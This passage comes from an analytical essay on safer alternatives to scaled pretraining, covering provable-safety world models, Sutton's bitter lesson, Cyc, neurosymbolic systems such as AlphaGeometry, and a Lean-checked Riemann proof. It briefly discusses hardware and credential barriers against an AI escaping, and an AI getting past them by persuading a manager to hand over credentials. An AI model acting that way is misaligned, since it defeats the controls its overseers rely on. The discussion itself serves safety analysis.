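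The world model can be incomplete too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware underneath. Small errors in a model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

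(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε is one in 10,000, this falls from 99 per cent for 100 steps to 37 per cent for 10,000. The paper therefore suggests letting a system run only for a limited time before verifying it again, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

One objection is that the world may be too complicated for any model to be good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers testing, although people may also trust a certificate more than its assumptions justify. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that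 works, while a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. The AI's model might also be encoded in weights that nobody can audit.

People are especially hard to model. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. It instead proposes listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever one they do. This is sound but can be very restrictive. If the list includes stabbing someone, a shop's AI could never prove that it was safe to sell a kitchen knife.

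The defenders' most practical reply is that many valuable tasks avoid these difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. None of these requires a definition of harm or a theory of human nature. Such barriers could make an attack or an escape much harder even if an AI's aims were bad, and the HACMS results suggest that some of them would withstand determined attackers. Whether they are enough depends on how much harm an AI could do without breaking them, for example by persuading a manager to hand over the credentials.

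These guarantees also support the case against scaled pretraining less than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the AI at the centre to be built in any particular way, so it can be an ordinary language model that nobody understands, and ARIA now expects general-purpose models to do much of the proving. If the proof for a firewall is sound, the firewall is secure against the attacks its specification covers, whatever the aims of the model that wrote it. Advice about a divorce cannot be proved good in this way, because nobody can specify precisely what good advice would be.

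## Whether the alternatives can match scaled pretraining

A hospital or a software company will not switch to a safer AI system that cannot do the work, so the alternatives have to come reasonably close to scaled pretraining in capability. The best-known argument for doubting that they can comes from a short 2019 essay.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He considers their advantage large and attributes it mainly to the falling cost of computing. During a typical project of a few years, the available computing power hardly changes, so building in human knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods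 that can use it perform better.

Suppose that expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times more computation would, and that the price of computing halves every two years. In a little under seven years, a general program with the same budget will match the expert program's current performance. The expert program can also use the cheaper computing, so it would keep its lead if it benefited equally. Sutton argues that it usually doesn't, because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computation.

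He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also won in Go some 20 years later, though learning from self-play mattered too. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Deep networks later did much better with very little built in.

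These examples show a pattern but don't prove that it always holds, because Sutton chose them and in each it was easy to measure which program was better. Successful systems also kept some built-in structure. Modern vision networks, for example, use convolution, which builds in human knowledge about images by looking for the same features in every part of an image. The practical question is how much structure to build in, and what kind.

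### What the lesson does not say

In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton names search and learning as the two methods he thinks can go on using more computation indefinitely. People often cite the essay as a reason to train ever larger networks on ever more text, but it doesn't mention language models or claim that whoever has the most data wins.

A learner that needed little text but a great deal of computation would fit Sutton's bitter lesson. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Nature feature from November 2025, is a careful summary, but it wrongly describes the lesson of chess as a victory for programs that were "fed lots of game data". In Sutton's account, the 1997 program won by search, and learning did not play a big role. AlphaZero later used no human games.

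The lesson doesn't rule out symbols either. A tree of legal chess moves is a symbolic structure, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, now searches one with the help of a neural network. Sutton opposes writing down the contents of a mind, such as how to think about space or objects, because he thinks those contents are endlessly complex. He wants developers to build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. He told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

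A system that invented its own symbols might escape this objection. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, hopes to build one that could go beyond what people know. But its symbols would have no labels, so people would have to work out what each one meant, much as they do with neurons in a neural network. Invented symbols therefore fit the bitter lesson better than hand-written ones, but they do less to make a system readable.

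Sutton doesn't think language models clearly support his argument. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he agreed that they use massive computation, but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run out of data and lose to systems that learn by trying things and seeing what works. That would be another case of the bitter lesson, with systems built on human text losing as chess programs built on expert knowledge once did.

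Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that nothing makes this impossible, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. He suggested that researchers get locked into the approach they know, though he said this was speculation. Patel also mentioned models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

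Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder consider synthetic data "a big mistake". So even if he is right that scaled pretraining will lose, it will lose to an agent that pursues rewards and doesn't imitate people, not to a successor to Cyc or a model trained on carefully written documents. Byrnes considers such reward-pursuing agents the most dangerous kind of system.

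### Four decades of Cyc

Cyc is the most thorough attempt to build human knowledge into an AI system, which Sutton advises against. Lenat began it in 1984, after his earlier discovery programs exhausted the rules he gave them and stopped producing new ideas. He concluded that a machine needs a broad base of common sense. He planned for people to enter this by hand, after which Cyc would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

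Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts people had to enter: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Such facts rarely appear in books, even children's books, because writers assume everyone knows them.

Cyc's staff found them by looking at what a reader must already know to understand ordinary sentences. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would write this down in logic, then make it as general as possible, for instance by replacing "horses" with "animals". Good generalisations saved a lot of work. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing,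 would have taken on the order of a hundred million statements. The staff instead gave Cyc the biological classification system and one rule for using it, which was to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other.

Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts Cyc's total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about eight minutes and $7 per assertion. That is cheap, but the work was hard to speed up. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent. Trained logicians' time also doesn't get cheaper every year the way computing power does.

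Speed was the other difficulty, because general-purpose reasoning is slow in a logic as expressive as Cyc's. Cyc's developers got around this by adding specialised reasoners. One stores the answers to chains of "is located in" questions in advance, and another recognises quadratic equations and applies the formula. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its developers often asked experts how they avoided the slow steps and wrote another reasoner.

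Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat disclosed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had switched it off about a decade earlier. Nothing changed, except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. A critic could cite this as a strong illustration of the bitter lesson, since the general method was useless and every gain in speed took more human expertise.

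Cyc did find practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that let doctors search for patients with particular combinations of conditions and explained each match. Another version flagged possible insider dealing after finding from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could link a genetic mutation to a patient's disease. Some of the chains implied further symptoms, which researchers could look for in patient records.

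But Cyc never began to learn the rest by itself, and Liu concludes that the project failed. Cyc did not compete on public benchmarks, so outsiders had little evidence that its common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary business software.

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models rather than replacing them. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that ChatGPT was much better at conversation. Cyc could check a language model's claims, trace the reasons for an answer, or generate billions of true statements for a model to train on. A language model could translate ordinary sentences into Cyc's logic, which would speed up the slowest part of the work on Cyc.

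They tried this with GPT-3, asking it to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Language models have since become far better at formal languages, so they could probably now write assertions much faster than Cyc's staff did. Checking the assertions would still be a problem, because a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from "people love their children", but not whether that assertion is true or when the exceptions matter.

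Exceptions also limit how far such a system can reason. Cyc can produce arguments a hundred steps long, but nearly all of its knowledge is only usually true. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a hundred-step argument would hold only 37 per cent of the time. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nature that turning common sense into mathematics "is almost surely a bad idea".

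### Networks joined to symbolic engines

Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs have a much better record than Cyc. Mao used a network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Scientific American, she said that a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and that the combined system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the combined system still reached 92 per cent. This is a large reduction in data, but people had already decided which objects and relations mattered.

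AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, solves olympiad geometry problems. Its symbolic engine works out everything that follows from the given diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 test problems, and the combination solved 25. The language model learned from about 100 million synthetic examples that the engine helped create, so it needed no human proofs.

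AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, learned to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It trained much as AlphaZero did, but its feedback came from checking proofs in Lean instead of from the results of games. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together earned 28 of 42 points on that year's olympiad problems, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

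A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants. The specialised hybrids had led for only about a year, which is roughly what Sutton would have predicted.

### Two readings of the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

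A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

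Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, has long held that neural networks need symbolic tools to reason reliably. Belle and Marcus reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs, and call neurosymbolic approaches the most promising path to robust reasoning. The Riemann proof can be read as support for this view. Lean is a symbolic system with exact rules, and nobody could have trusted 17 million lines from a language model without Lean to check them. People wrote much of Mathlib, so the proof also rests on a large body of structured human knowledge.

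In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus adds that the result took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He doubts that current AI could have done it alone and says the proof does not mean general human-level AI has arrived.

The opposing reading is that scaled pretraining won, because Claude is a general-purpose language model and nobody had to design a special engine for number theory, as Google DeepMind had done for geometry. Claude supplied the structure and used Lean as a tool, as a mathematician might. Lean can reject a bad step, but it can't choose which idea to try next.

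The opposing reading seems to better explain how AI finds proofs, since models had already reached gold-medal level without a proof checker, but Marcus's view better explains why people can rely on a proof that nobody has read in full. Lean may also have helped with discovery by catching mistakes along the way, so its roles in finding and checking proofs are hard to separate completely.

A language model whose work a symbolic program checks is neurosymbolic under Mättas, Järv and Tammet's strict definition, so Marcus can fairly count Claude with Lean as a success for his side. But such a system is not an alternative to scaled pretraining, because its central component is a model produced by scaled pretraining. People can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid, but not to find out what other goals the model that wrote it might have.

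Mathlib also helps explain what went wrong with Cyc. Volunteers wrote this large body of formal knowledge by hand, and people use it, so such projects can succeed. But unlike Cyc's staff, the volunteers work with mathematical definitions, which have no exceptions, and they have Lean to catch any step that doesn't follow.

The proof is also a warning that explicit reasoning can be hard to read. Every step is explicit, yet Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is almost unreadable and came without a paper explaining it in ordinary language. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still assumes thirteen of the steps it needs without proving them.

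This may improve quickly. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. AI could also help shorten and explain other large symbolic systems, although people would then depend on AI to understand them.

### Where structured systems already have the advantage

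In some fields, a system doesn't have to match a language model at everything, because the rules are stable, mistakes can do serious harm, and someone has to justify each decision. *Neurosymbolic AI for Safe and Trustworthy High-Stakes Applications* argues for hybrid systems in medical diagnosis, welfare decisions and autonomous vehicles, on the grounds that purely neural systems can invent facts, show bias and fail to explain their outputs.

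Welfare is perhaps the clearest case. The law already states who qualifies for a payment, and an applicant who is refused one may want to appeal. If a program applies the written rules, an official can point to the rule that led to the refusal. A language model might be better at reading the applicant's letters and bank statements, but the rule-based program could still make the decision from the information the model extracts. The official would have to check that the model had read the documents correctly.

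Search engines and businesses also rely on large databases of explicit facts. Google's Knowledge Graph, which Cyc helped to inspire, holds more than 500 billion facts. These uses show that structured knowledge can be commercially viable, though mostly as a component or in a narrow role. But they do little to reduce the risk from general-purpose systems, which people want because they can handle tasks nobody has written rules for.

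### Who would build a safer system

A safer design reduces risk only if people use it. Suppose that a new kind of system carries a tenth of the risk of a language model for the same amount of use, and wins 5 per cent of the market. If risk is proportional to use, the total falls by only 4.5 per cent. A safety component that works alongside existing models has the advantage of not having to replace them. That is one attraction of Bengio's plan to begin with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

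In an online AI safety discussion, one participant asked why the field wasn't pursuing neurosymbolic systems such as HOUDINI. HOUDINI builds solutions by combining small neural networks with standard programming operations, such as applying the same function to every item in a list. People can read how the pieces fit together, even if they can't read the networks themselves.

One commenter asked who would make the switch. By their figures, 77 per cent of venture funding was going to existing approaches to AI, and OpenAI alone was getting 26 per cent. Someone would have to persuade companies, investors or governments to change course despite strong competitive pressure.

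Another participant thought the real obstacle was that nobody knew of a neurosymbolic design meaningfully safer than deep learning, rather than a lack of money. They argued that if someone discovered a design that could lead to general AI and had strong safety guarantees, a new company could raise funds and hire people to build it. They also thought it a serious mistake that so few alignment researchers were looking for a safer neurosymbolic design.

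The first commenter agreed that such a company might well get funding, but doubted that funding would be enough, because to matter the company would have to build general AI before the leading laboratories did or get them to adopt its methods. The commenter suggested aiming for adoption. A small company could develop its design far enough to show that it works, is safer and would cause only a modest delay, and then sell itself to a leading laboratory.

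The claim that no known design is meaningfully safer fits what researchers have found about reasoning shortcuts, leakage and the limits of readable rules. It is weaker as a prediction about future designs, because few people have looked for safer ones. The two obstacles also reinforce each other, because investors want evidence of safety and capability before they pay for a large system, and researchers can't get that evidence without building one.

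Adoption would be easiest if the safer method also made systems more capable or cheaper. Nobody had to promote hybrid systems for mathematics, because they solved problems that nothing else could at the time. Developers now pair language models with proof checkers for the same reason. Structure is therefore most likely to spread where it improves performance. Developers will drop a readable component once an unreadable one works better, unless a law or a customer requires them to keep it.

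### If a data-efficient learner succeeded

A learner that needed far less data would not have this problem. Companies would adopt it eagerly, since data is expensive and scarce in some fields. But it might spread too fast for anyone to control.

Governments can keep track of the leading models partly because few companies can afford the computing power needed to train one. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train needed only a thousandth of the data, with no extra computation on each piece, training would take 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. Many more organisations could then train one.

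The method might also be easy to copy. Reproducing a leading language model takes trillions of words and a large collection of expert examples, whereas a better learning algorithm might fit into a research paper or a few thousand lines of code. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need comparatively little computing power, and worries that it could go from obscure research to superhuman ability before the rest of the world could react.

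However, a method that needs less data may not need less computation. The best results so far have come from using more computation per word, by training on the same text hundreds of times or training several networks on it. If a breakthrough worked like that, it would still need large data centres, which governments could continue to monitor. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that a learner can manage with little data and little computation, but nobody knows how to reproduce this in a machine.

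Competition would also push companies to give up the safety benefit of a data-efficient learner, which is that people could read and screen everything it learned from. A learner that does well with 100 million words would probably do even better with a trillion, and its owners would already have the trillion. If a company used only the small, screened collection, its system would lack knowledge and skill that rivals could add to theirs with little extra effort.
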